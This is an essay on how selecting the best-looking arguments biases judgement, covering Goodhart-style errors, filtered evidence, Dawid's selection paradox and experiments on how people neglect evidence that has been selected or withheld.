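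It is unclear how heavy the tails of people's judging errors are. Bailey (2016) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields, and compared the disagreements between them with the scientists' reported uncertainties. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as common as they would be under a bell curve. If errors in professional measurements have such heavy tails, errors in judging arguments may well have them too, though nobody can check an argument against a second instrument. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues examined two AI models that rate answers and found ratings consistent with light tails.

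### Errors that depend on how good the argument is

The theorems about heavy tails assume that error and true force are independent. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found this implausible. People choose a measure because it works in ordinary cases, but in unusual cases it may be unrelated to what they want, or even opposed to it.

Kwa and colleagues use an example to show that the good result for light tails is fragile. Suppose true force has a standard deviation of 1. The columnist judges an argument perfectly if its true force is above 1 or below −1, but her errors on the mediocre arguments in between have a standard deviation of 2. About one argument in a billion has a true force of 6 or more, but about one mediocre argument in 500 looks that strong. Nearly all of her highest ratings therefore go to mediocre arguments, and the average true force of the arguments above the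 threshold stays below 1, however high the threshold is. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but it is 1, because arguments near the top of the mediocre range need the smallest errors to pass.) If she made equally large errors on every argument, the average would grow without limit, so judging the best arguments more accurately has made her top choice worse.

The result is even worse if her errors are largest for the weakest arguments. That seems plausible, because a confused argument full of undefined terms is harder to rate than a clear one, so its ratings will vary more. Gui and colleagues proved that even normally distributed errors can then make the best-looking option worse than a random pick, and in one of their simulations this happened when they searched over more options.

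Errors can also have a direction. If the columnist tends to overrate weak arguments and underrate strong ones, her errors are negatively correlated with true force. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal model to such cases. If k is the covariance between true force and error, the fraction of a high rating that is true force becomes

(σv² + k)/(σv² + σe² + 2k)

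Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true force varies more than the errors do. This keeps the ratio of expected true force to apparent force positive, so stronger selection still finds better arguments. Without that assumption, the ratio can be negative. For example, if true force has a standard deviation of 1, the errors have a standard deviation of 3, and the correlation between them is −0.5, then the best-looking of 100 arguments has an average apparent force of 6.6 and an average true force of −0.5. Such an argument should make a reader slightly less confident in the claim it supports.

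They also worked through an example with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger when the true value is smaller. As selection became stronger, the true value fell to its minimum, well below the average it returns to when the errors are independent. It fell faster when the errors had a lighter tail, so a lighter tail is not always safer.

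## Many arguments about one claim

The newspaper columnist had one argument for each of many claims. More often, a person hears several arguments for the same claim. A lobbyist who wants a new bridge looks for reasons to build it and brings a politician the best ones. Those reasons are filtered evidence, which is evidence that reaches a person because it supports a particular claim. Even if every reason is sound and the politician judges each one perfectly, she will become too confident if she treats them as a random sample of the evidence.

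### The four best arguments

Gwern (2012), in *Biased information as anti-information*, reproduces an online chat in which the participant nshepperd worked out an example. The quality of arguments for a claim follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The curve is centred on 1.05 if the claim is true and on 0.95 if it is false, since true claims tend to have better arguments. An advocate shows his four best arguments, with qualities of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

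An argument's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it supports the claim. It is the height of the curve for true claims at the argument's quality, divided by the height of the curve for false claims at the same quality. For an argument of quality x, the logarithm of this ratio is 2.5(x − 1). The four arguments add 0.25, 0.225, 0.2 and 0.175 to the log-odds, or 0.85 in total. If they were a random sample, they would together favour the claim by 2.34 to 1.

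But the advocate chose them because they were his best, so the listener also learns that all his other arguments have a quality below 1.07. The probability that an argument falls below 1.07 is 0.540 if the claim is true and 0.726 if it is false. If he had n arguments, n − 4 of them fell below that level, and

likelihood ratio = 2.34 × (0.540/0.726)ⁿ⁻⁴

(The full formula also counts the ways of choosing four arguments from n, but that number is the same whether or not the claim is true, so it cancels.)

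| Arguments the advocate had | Likelihood ratio for the claim |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.34 |
| 6 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.02 |

Each argument he left out lowers the log-odds by 0.30. If he chose the four from ten, a listener who started at even odds should end with a credence of 0.28, while one who forgot about the selection would end at 0.70. So the same four arguments can count for or against the claim, depending on how many he left out.

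The best of ten arguments should have a quality of about 1.36 if the claim is true and about 1.26 if it is false. A best argument of only 1.10 is weak in both cases, but it is less likely if the claim is true, so it is evidence against the claim. Gwern's explanation is that a person's other arguments can be no stronger than their best one.

Filtered arguments can still support a claim. Suppose the advocate's four best arguments had qualities of 1.36, 1.25, 1.18 and 1.13, about what we would expect from the best four of ten arguments for a true claim. They would favour the claim by 2.7 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 if the same four were a random sample.

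The listener rarely knows n. If she thinks six and ten are equally likely, the ratio for the original four arguments is 0.58. n may also be evidence itself. nshepperd pointed out that if a listener expects a long list and the advocate can think of only two arguments, he probably doesn't have many more.

### What the speaker would have said otherwise

The correction depends on the speaker's rule for choosing what to say. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both possibilities equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky remarks that the probability of a bias towards heads could now be almost anything. Three possible rules show how much it can vary:

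| Speaker's rule | What the report implies |
|---|---|
| Pick three flips before seeing them, and report the results | 8 to 1 for a bias towards heads |
| Report three heads whenever there are at least three | 1.4 to 1 for a bias towards heads |
| Report every head | 16 to 1 for a bias towards tails |

Under the last rule, silence about the other seven flips means that they were all tails.

A listener who is wrong about how a speaker chooses what to report can end up believing almost anything, even if the speaker never lies. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, imagines a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. In ten thousand flips it will still land tails about a hundred times, and a reporter could read out only those flips to someone who thinks the reporter is impartial.

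Yudkowsky warns against dismissing an unwelcome argument just because an interested party selected it. Someone who cares enough about a dispute to be annoyed by an opponent's argument probably already knows her own side's best arguments, so hearing the opponent gives her no reason to think her side has other good ones she hasn't heard. Correcting for this selection matters most for someone who is new to the question and has heard only one side.

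### Remembering the losing arguments

Now suppose a woman thought of all ten arguments herself and remembers them. She doesn't need the factor that the listener applied six times, because she knows the six missing qualities and can use them directly. If they are 1.05, 1.04, 1.02, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.88, they lower the log-odds by 0.25, and the ten arguments together favour the claim by 1.8 to 1. If they are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, they lower the log-odds by 2.63, and the odds are about 6 to 1 against the claim.

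Once she has counted all ten arguments, she should make no further correction for having searched widely. The ones she discarded may well lower her credence, but she learns nothing new from knowing which four are best, because that follows from the quality of all ten.

This remains true if she makes mistakes. The optimizer's curse means she probably overrates her best arguments, but for the same reason she probably underrates her worst ones. If her errors average zero, so does the error in the sum of all ten ratings. Her estimate becomes biased when she counts only the top-rated argument, because she then keeps its inflated rating and ignores the other nine.

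Forgetting puts her in the listener's position, because a month later she may remember only her favourite argument. She can make the listener's correction if she remembers rejecting about nine others, but if she has forgotten them completely, she will treat her favourite as an argument that simply occurred to her.

*A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* describes a similar gap between a drug company and the public. The company runs a series of experiments and publishes a result only if there were few failures. The note's question is whether selection affects both parties in the same way. The company can count every experiment if it has kept its records, while the public has to allow for experiments it has never heard of.

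### Selection and Bayesian inference

Statisticians have argued about a closely related question. In 1994 Philip Dawid described what others now call his selection paradox. Classical statistics requires a correction when someone chooses which quantity to estimate after looking at the data. Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior (the credences held before the data) into a posterior (the credences held afterwards), seems not to need one. The posterior already takes account of all the data, so it is the same whether the quantity, as Dawid put it, "was chosen in advance or selected in the light of the data".

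Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated this with a simulation of drug tests. Each run had ten drugs whose true effects followed a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the measurement errors had a variance of 4, so on average a fifth of any measured effect should be real. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. The real fraction of the measured effect was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measurements, but a given measurement implied the same true effect on average in both groups. The same was true of the columnist's ratings.

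Selecting the best result has a different effect when all the data concern a single quantity. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) compares two experiments. In one, a scientist measures ten treatments 20 times each and reports the treatment with the highest average. In the other, she measures one treatment 200 times, splits the results at random into ten groups of 20, and reports the highest group average. A Bayesian with a simple prior doesn't need to correct the first report for selection, but does need to correct the second. The average in the second report is too high by 1.54 standard deviations, and the nine unreported groups contain most of the evidence about the treatment. An advocate who presents only the most convincing of ten arguments for one claim is like the scientist in the second experiment.

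Even with ten treatments, the losing treatments' results can matter. Drugs in the same class may tend to work about equally well, in which case each drug's result is evidence about the others. In one of Senn's examples, the best drug has a measured effect of 3, the others average 1, and the errors have half the variance of the true effects. Taken alone, the best drug has an estimated true effect of 2. If all drugs in the class have exactly the same true effect, Senn's formula lowers this estimate to 1.6 when there is one other drug, 1.3 when there are four and 1.0 when there are 99. If half of the variance in true effects lies between classes, the estimate stays at 2 however many drugs there are. If less than half does, the estimate rises slightly above 2. Once a statistician knows all the drugs' results, knowing that this drug came first doesn't change the estimate.

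A columnist who gets all her claims from one conspiracy website is probably dealing with a class of this kind. If 19 of the arguments are poor, she should be more suspicious of the twentieth.

A wrong prior also brings the bias back. Suppose the columnist's judging errors have a standard deviation of 1, like the true force of the arguments, but she believes the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. She then counts 80 percent of each rating as true force, when she should count only 50 percent. Her estimate for an argument picked at random is still right on average, because the ratings average zero. But her discounted estimate is too high by 0.65 for the best of ten arguments, and by 1.37 for the best of a thousand. In a comment on Senn's post, Dawid similarly warned that the choice of prior can matter enormously more when people choose what to estimate after looking at the data, and that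 a convenient prior may lead to conclusions that nobody should believe.

Others reject the claim that Bayesians can ignore selection. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows that they must correct for it if the unknown quantity is a fixed constant or if the prior is uninformative. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also questions the claim when data reach the statistician only if they fall within a certain range. Much of this disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about how selection happens. If a magazine looks at a new claim every week and prints only impressive arguments, ordinary shrinkage is enough, as it was for Senn's ten drugs. But readers also need to correct for the unimpressive arguments if the magazine keeps commissioning arguments for the same claim until one is impressive.

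### Trying to raise a credence by searching

Someone who wants to believe a claim might hope to get there by looking only for arguments in its favour. If she reasons perfectly, she can't expect this to work. Her credence now must equal the average of the credences she might have afterwards, weighted by how probable each of them is:

P(claim) = P(evidence)·P(claim given evidence) + P(no evidence)·P(claim given no evidence)

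The LessWrong entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* stresses that this balance involves the size of the changes as well as their direction.

Suppose a listener who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false asks nshepperd's advocate for the best of his ten arguments. The chance that its quality is above 1.25 is 82 percent if the claim is true and 50 percent if it is false. She therefore has a 66 percent chance of hearing an argument that good, which would raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.62, and a 34 percent chance of hearing a weaker one, which would lower it to 0.26. Her expected credence is still 0.5 because the possible fall is larger than the possible rise but less likely.

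In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, the philosopher Bernhard Salow considers a man who wants to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. He could talk mainly to people who probably have a high opinion of him. Another philosopher, Derek Parfit, had suggested a similar method for religion, reading books by believers and avoiding books by atheists. Salow replies that a person who picks up a creationist book already expects it to contain facts that look bad for evolution. If those facts are less impressive than he expected, he should become more confident in evolution. The same goes for a juror who has heard only the prosecution.

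Salow's claim is about evidence, so it doesn't rule out cruder ways of influencing one's own beliefs. Someone could print the case against a favourite belief in Comic Sans and be less persuaded by it. They could also ask a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular, and then forget having asked. Salow sets such cases aside because they rely on irrationality or lost information. But these cases may matter most for real people, who do forget how many arguments they rejected.

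Salow's formal proof has two further limits that matter for arguments. It covers only inquiries that bring in new evidence, and Salow leaves open whether it extends to armchair thinking. It also assumes that a person can always tell from her evidence what that evidence is. To defend this assumption, Salow imagines a friend who paints a white wall red if the man is popular and shines a red light on it if he isn't. Suppose that seeing a truly red wall proved to the man that it was red, while seeing the lit wall gave him no evidence either way. He could then gain evidence of his popularity without risking the loss of any. Salow finds this absurd and concludes that the assumption must hold.

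Philosophers who reject the assumption think some evidence is ambiguous, so that even a rational person can be unsure how to read it. She might then be able to predict which way an inquiry will shift her beliefs. Arguments seem especially likely to be ambiguous, since people often can't tell how strong an argument is. So the theorem applies to the listener in the example, who knows both curves, but it is less clear that it applies to someone puzzling over a difficult argument.

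### Stopping at a convincing argument

People often look for arguments until they find one that convinces them. This seems to guarantee success, and Salow discusses an apparent counterexample to his view that works the same way. An experimenter knows a coin is either fair or biased towards heads. She keeps flipping it until heads outnumber tails, which is certain to happen eventually.

Success in this sense isn't always evidence of bias. Suppose a biased coin lands heads two thirds of the time. If heads take the lead on the first flip, the result favours bias by 4 to 3. If they first lead after seven flips, the result slightly favours a fair coin, and if they first lead after 99 flips (50 heads and 49 tails), it favours a fair coin by about 240 to 1. Even when the coin is fair, 69 percent of these experiments end within five flips and weakly favour bias. The less common longer experiments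 offset this by favouring a fair coin, sometimes strongly.

The same reasoning limits how likely someone is to reach a chosen credence by continuing to collect evidence. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 and plans to collect evidence until she reaches 0.9. If she reasons perfectly, her chance of ever getting there is at most five in nine, because a higher chance would make her average final credence greater than 0.5.

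Errors in judging arguments make the habit more dangerous. Suppose a man considers arguments for a claim until he finds one that he thinks deserves a shift of at least 3 in log-odds. If the arguments' true force and his errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1, then on average he will consider 59 arguments and overrate the one he accepts by 1.75. The average overrating is the same however many arguments he rejected first, but he also ignores whatever evidence the rejected arguments provide.

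He may also apply the rule to one side only. If he stops as soon as he finds a good argument for his own view, but keeps looking after he finds one against it, he will search one side more thoroughly than the other.

### When one side gets more of the search

Suppose the arguments for and against a claim are equally good on average. An argument's true force is the weight it would deserve if it had turned up by chance. On both sides, true force and the error in judging it each have a standard deviation of 1. The claim's many supporters consider 100 arguments for it, and its few opponents consider 10 against it.

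As in the columnist's case, the best of 100 arguments has an average apparent force of 3.55, and the best of ten has 2.18. A newcomer who hears and weighs only these two will shift by 1.37 in log-odds, or about 4 to 1 in favour. That shift is entirely spurious because it comes from the number of arguments each side considered. If the supporters had considered a thousand, the shift would have been about 11 to 1.

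Better judgement solves only part of the problem. If everyone judged every argument perfectly, the difference would still be 0.97, or 2.6 to 1. The best argument for the claim really is stronger than the best argument against it, and even a careful newcomer would find no flaw in it. She has to compare each argument instead with the best one she would expect from a search of that size. Neither is better than expected, so she should keep her original view.

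In *Argument Selection Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson applies this reasoning to public debates. Adding up the arguments one has heard can mislead if people have put far more effort into finding, polishing and publicizing those on one side. For some claims, nearly everyone is keen to repeat the supporting arguments and ridicule the opposing ones. Hanson's examples include the claims that school and medicine are valuable. He thinks people should believe such claims somewhat less than the arguments they have heard would suggest.

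One remedy is to consider every argument below a certain level of complexity, so that the list doesn't depend on how much effort anyone put in. Hanson points out that simple arguments may still favour one side. His example is the theory that the American government was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. Most people dismiss it for simple reasons and few of them look further, whereas believers study obscure details at length. Simple arguments will therefore be biased against the theory and complex ones towards it.

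The reason for the unequal effort matters too. Hanson says that academics lean left and that very academic arguments about policy strongly favour left-wing policies. There is little selection bias if academics started out evenly divided and moved left because of the arguments they found, but there could be a lot if they leaned left from the start for other reasons. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, since most people on either side will sincerely say that the arguments persuaded them.

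A listener can discount a friend's argument if the friend is known for arguing well, so a reputation for cleverness should make a person less persuasive. Hanson notes that this works less well once arguments have passed through many people, and listeners must then judge whole communities. He also suggests that people who can't make such adjustments might reasonably avoid the most suspect sources. One of his readers replied that choosing sources this way could create its own selection bias. That seems right, particularly for someone who finds the other side's sources the most suspect.

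How quickly someone finds a strong argument is also informative. Suppose a student finds one for a claim within ten minutes. If the speed mainly shows that the topic has many strong arguments on both sides, it makes sense for her to expect that equally strong arguments against the claim would take little more work to find, and not to change her mind much until she has looked. But if she has reason to think that true claims have more strong arguments than false ones, the quick find is also evidence for the claim. She can distinguish the two explanations by spending ten minutes looking for arguments against it. This test can still mislead her if strong arguments for one side are socially unacceptable, because people who know them may keep quiet.

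### When the best arguments are more informative

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that a listener can sometimes learn at least as much from an argument that an advocate selected as from a random one. In the paper's basic model, an evaluator wants to learn an unknown quantity from observations that each equal that quantity plus random noise. The paper compares a random sample with an equally large sample of the highest observations from a bigger set. The evaluator knows the size of the bigger set and how the selection worked.

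Since she knows this, she can subtract the amount by which selection raises the observations. What matters to her is how widely the selected observations scatter. The effect on scatter depends on the noise:

- With bell-curve noise, the highest observations scatter less than random ones, so they are more informative. The highest of ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single random draw.
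- With exponential noise, whose upper tail is thicker, the highest observations scatter more and are less informative. The corresponding figure for the highest of ten is 1.24.
- With noise from the Gumbel distribution, which lies between these cases, selection raises the observations without changing their scatter, so it makes no difference.

In nshepperd's example, the two curves for argument quality are 0.1 apart, which is half a standard deviation. The curves for the best of ten arguments are also 0.1 apart, but they are narrower, so the gap is 0.85 of a standard deviation. A politician with time for only one argument should therefore ask the lobbyist for his best one, as long as she knows he chose it from ten. She would learn even more by hearing all ten.

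If the advocate can search easily, letting him choose what to present can also save the listener work. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that when noise follows a bell curve, for example, she can do better by asking for one selected observation than by paying for a random sample of any size. The advocate has a reason to search widely, she expects him to, and he does the work. Examiners do something similar when they let candidates choose their questions. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, candidates draw two subjects at random and speak on the one they prefer. Whether that choice makes the examination more accurate depends on how performance varies from one subject to another.

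The result is sensitive to the shape of the noise. As the number of draws grows without limit, the evaluator learns the quantity exactly if the noise's upper tail thins out fast enough, as a bell curve's does. She never learns it exactly if the noise is exponential, but a distribution arbitrarily close to the exponential can reverse that conclusion. Di Tillio and colleagues also exclude tails heavier than exponential, which errors in scientific measurements may well have. Most importantly, the listener must know how many arguments the speaker chose from. A politician who wrongly thinks the lobbyist had only four arguments will treat the lobbyist's four best as a random sample.

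### Whether an ideal listener is possible

In these examples the listener considers only a few rules that the speaker might follow. An ideal Bayesian listener would be able to learn the rule of any speaker, but there is an argument that no computer program could do this. It involves an honest speaker who recites theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

1. The listener believes that whatever the speaker says is true.
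2. She considers the hypothesis that he will eventually recite every theorem and nothing else. After hearing enough theorems, she gives this hypothesis a probability above one half.
3. For every theorem, she must then give a probability above one half that he will recite it sooner or later. Since she thinks he is honest, she must also give a probability above one half that it is true.
4. Anyone could now use her credences to separate the theorems from the statements that the axioms disprove. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all such statements, so no program can have credences like hers.

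Critics say the argument's mistake is to expect a listener to see immediately everything that an endless process will produce, and that the problem has little to do with honesty or filtered evidence. They add that she can't perfectly model a speaker who may be as complicated as she is. Defenders reply that standard probability theory requires her to see all this, because a hypothesis includes all its consequences from the moment she considers it. They say each assumption is harmless alone, and the contradiction appears only when she both trusts the speaker and learns his rule. But they accept that the result is mainly a problem for orthodox Bayesian theory.

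The critics seem to be right about the source of the difficulty. Standard probability theory has the same difficulty explaining how the chess player learns something from an argument about pieces she can already see. A listener who hears four arguments out of ten has a different problem, which is finding out that there were ten. The result doesn't affect her, since she can do her calculation in a few lines.

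## How people judge selected and self-made arguments

A listener who hears an advocate's best four arguments out of ten should discount them. Real arguments are poorly suited to testing whether people do this, because nobody knows their true strength. Many experimenters have instead used sticks, numbers or lettered balls, for which they can calculate the right answer.

### Weak evidence from someone with a motive

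*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) describes a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides the average is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Suppose the contestant who wants a long average shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, the stick helps his case slightly, but if it is the longest of the five, the average is almost certainly below 5 inches.

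The 723 participants first looked at an example set and said which stick they expected each contestant to show. They then acted as the judge and rated their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 meant undecided. Among the 67 percent who expected contestants to show their strongest stick, a weak stick backfired, lowering belief in the contestant's case to 34.7 on average. Among the others, belief stayed at 50.1.

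Even the suspicious participants probably discounted too little. If every whole number of inches is equally likely and the contestant always shows his longest stick, a 6-inch stick means there is less than a 3 percent chance that the average is above 5 inches. If he picks the stick at random, the chance is 54 percent. The suspicious participants discounted by little more than a third of the difference between those two chances, though some of them may have thought that he only usually shows his longest stick. Barnett and colleagues also measured expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid.

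### Evidence that stays out of sight

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people allow for evidence that a source has held back. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money by estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added others to make three.

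In one round the first number was 150, and participants who guessed high then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers had to be below 100, which makes them 70 on average, so the best estimate was 110. The 74 participants who had to work this out gave a median estimate of 120. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and their median estimate was 110.

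Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for the correct estimate, to 1, for averaging only the visible numbers. Over eight rounds, neglect was 0.4 to 0.6 higher in the group with missing numbers than in the control group. In another version, participants got feedback on six practice rounds, and Enke found no sign that it helped. The typical answers of 60 percent of participants matched either the correct calculation or complete neglect, rather than falling in between.

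Enke's further tests suggest that participants often failed to correct for the missing numbers because those numbers never came to mind, rather than because the correction was too hard. In two versions of the task, a missing number was always 70 if the participant had guessed high, so the correction was equally easy in both. Participants still neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were awkward to average. An on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut neglect by about half.

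The amount of selection should matter too, and *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) varied it directly. The experiment assigned 414 students to be senders or receivers. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball in a red urn had a 45 percent chance of carrying the letter A and a 10 percent chance of carrying a D, and in a yellow urn these chances were reversed. B and C lay in between. The sender knew the urn's colour, drew up to 50 balls and could show the receiver at most one or three of them, depending on the session. Senders earned more if the receiver thought red more probable, and receivers earned more for accuracy. Receivers always knew how many balls the sender had drawn.

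When the sender had drawn only one ball and it was an A, receivers gave red a probability of 0.82 on average, which is the right answer for a random ball. When the sender had drawn 50 balls and showed an A, the average was 0.64. Fifty balls from either urn nearly always include an A, so if senders always showed their best ball, the right answer would have been almost exactly 0.5. But a minority of senders avoided showing good balls from a yellow urn, apparently because they disliked misleading people, which made an A more informative. Farina and colleagues therefore compared the receivers' guesses with the best response to what senders actually did.

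| Balls the sender could show | Balls the sender drew | Fall in receivers' guesses | Fall that would have been best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 | 50 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 50 | 28 | 43 |

The falls are in percentage points, relative to sessions in which the sender drew no more balls than he could show. They compare messages with equally good letters. Receivers made between 64 and 80 percent of the adjustment they should have made. They clearly understood that a sender with more choice deserves more suspicion, but even after 15 rounds with feedback, their guesses were about 10 points too high when the sender showed a single ball chosen from 50.

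Farina and colleagues show with a simple model that a mixture of fully skeptical and fully naive receivers would produce roughly this pattern. Such a mixture also fits the two clusters in Enke's data. An average discount of two thirds may thus come from some people who correct for selection completely and others who hardly correct for it. Outside the laboratory, listeners also have to guess how many arguments a speaker chose from, and they may well discount less.

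In two other experiments, people also failed to account for selection. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, used an investment game where people learned from each other's results. They found that selection neglect was more severe when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors leave behind a more flattering set of results. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports that senders who could reveal two attributes instead of one expected receivers to become suspicious of whatever they left out, particularly if they revealed only one, but the receivers did not become suspicious.

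### What being chosen implies

Economists have found a similar failure in the acquiring-a-company game. A buyer makes a single offer for a company that is worth 50% more to the buyer than to its owner. Only the owner knows what it is worth to her, and she accepts any offer at least that high. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) reanalysed a version that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman ran in 1994, in which a computer played the owner.

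Suppose the owner's value is equally likely to be anything from $1.50 to $6.00. A naive buyer reasons that the company is worth $3.75 to the owner on average, and therefore about $5.63 to him. He weighs this against the price and the chance of acceptance, and offers $3.56. But the owner accepts $3.56 only if the company is worth between $1.50 and $3.56 to her. The average in that range is $2.53, which makes the company worth about $3.80 to him. When she accepts, he expects a profit of $2.06 but makes 23 cents on average. The best offer is $3.00. Holt and Sherman's participants offered even more than the naive buyer would.

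The naive buyer's forecast is much worse than his decision. He earns an average of 10.7 cents per offer, counting refused offers as zero, compared with 12.5 cents for the best offer.

Holt and Sherman also ran a version in which the owner's value was between $0.50 and $1.00. There the naive offer is $0.81 and the best offer is $1.00, because raising the offer brings in the more valuable companies. Participants offered even less than $0.81. Ignoring what acceptance implies about the company's value would lead people to bid too high in the other version and too low in this one, whereas optimism or eagerness to win would explain only the high offers.

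People make this mistake even when no second person is involved. Cohen and Li describe a 2009 experiment in which Gary Charness and Dan Levin replaced the owner with a card that the participant turned over, and people still offered too much. Most of the overbidding disappeared when Charness and Levin presented a simpler version as an explicit choice between lotteries, so that participants didn't have to work out what an accepted offer would imply.

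*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) treats the game as the same kind of problem as the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Most people refuse to switch to the remaining door, although switching raises their chance of winning. They see that there is nothing behind the opened door but overlook how the host chose it.

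Practice helps only slowly. In one auction that Cohen and Li discuss, the prize is the sum of two random numbers between 1 and 4, and each of the two bidders sees a different one. A bidder who sees 1.50 and ignores what winning implies about the other number would bid 4.00. In the symmetric equilibrium, she bids 3.00, because she is likely to win only if the other number is lower than hers. Inexperienced bidders with that number bid about 4.3, and experienced ones about 4.0. In a different laboratory auction, construction managers with years of real bidding experience did no better than students. They had probably learned rules of thumb for their own trade that they did not apply in the laboratory.

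Someone who keeps the best of twenty arguments is in much the same position as the buyer with the card. She may easily overlook that an argument's ranking first is information about her own errors. But the evidence that this oversight is the underlying cause is much stronger for games than for arguments. Cohen and Li say that their theory does not cover the version without an opponent. Enke's reminder also removed only half of the neglect, so some people probably think of the missing evidence but fail to correct for it.

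### Leniency towards one's own arguments

Choosing the most convincing argument tends to favor arguments that a person overrates, so it matters how carefully people judge their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked 237 people online to solve five logic problems and explain each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, along with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers told participants that they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's.

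Slightly under half of the participants did not notice that the argument was their own, and 56 percent of them rejected it. They rejected it more often if it supported a wrong answer (42 of 64 people, or 66 percent) than if it supported the right one (18 of 44, or 41 percent). In a second experiment with 174 people, the overall figure was similar, at 58 percent.

Among people who missed the trick, the share with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 percent, but this exaggerates how well they judged the arguments. Most had originally been wrong, and the researchers had told them that they had given what was actually the right answer, so they became correct by keeping it. About 51 percent would have ended up with the right answer even if they had rejected good and bad arguments equally often. They rejected 66 percent of the bad arguments and 41 percent of the good ones, which is better evidence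 that people can find flaws in their own arguments when they believe that someone else wrote them.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to have done well on the problems. Excluding them may have left the researchers with people who were paying little attention. This makes the 56 percent a doubtful estimate for careful reasoners.

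Whether people wrote an argument may also matter less than whether they agree with its conclusion. The participants believed they had given a different answer, so they read their own argument as opposing their view. In three experiments on political claims, *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* found that people rated good arguments above bad ones, but that agreeing with the conclusion could change a rating more than the argument's quality could. Agreement therefore acts as a shared error that raises the ratings of all the arguments for a favoured claim.

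People also overrate arguments they have not yet produced. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification* (2014), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they could justify their position on an issue, then to write out the justification and rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower, and the drop was larger for issues people cared about strongly. When participants considered counterarguments first, caring strongly about an issue no longer inflated their initial rating. Writing an argument down seems to help people notice some of its weaknesses, though Trouche and colleagues' results suggest that they still miss many.

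### Searching on one side

Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied the search for reasons in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). They gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how confident they were in the answer they chose. People are usually overconfident on such questions. Listing reasons for and against both answers before choosing brought participants' confidence closer to their accuracy.

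In a second experiment, participants chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it or one of each. Only writing reasons against the answer improved the match between confidence and accuracy. People probably look for supporting reasons without being asked, so a request for one more changes little. This part of the bias can arise even if a person judges every reason correctly, because she has filtered the evidence she collected.

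A more recent experiment suggests that assigning people a side to argue can shift how they say they would vote. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, randomly assigned people to argue for or against real American ballot proposals. Everyone read background information before arguing. When people learned their side after reading, those who argued in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those who argued against. When they learned it before reading, the difference was nearly 12 percent.

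A perfect reasoner would reach the same view whichever came first, so the increase suggests that people read the information differently once they had a case to make. Little and Nunnari found no such effect of order in a companion study, where participants learned which party's politicians supported a proposal but did not have to argue. Having to defend an answer may therefore interfere with fair judgment more than belonging to a party does.

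### When reasons are hard to find

Some experiments suggest that people correct for a difficult search, at least roughly. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), asked people to recall either six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. Those asked for twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves less assertive, at 5.2 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.3. When people could blame the difficulty on background music, the effect reversed.

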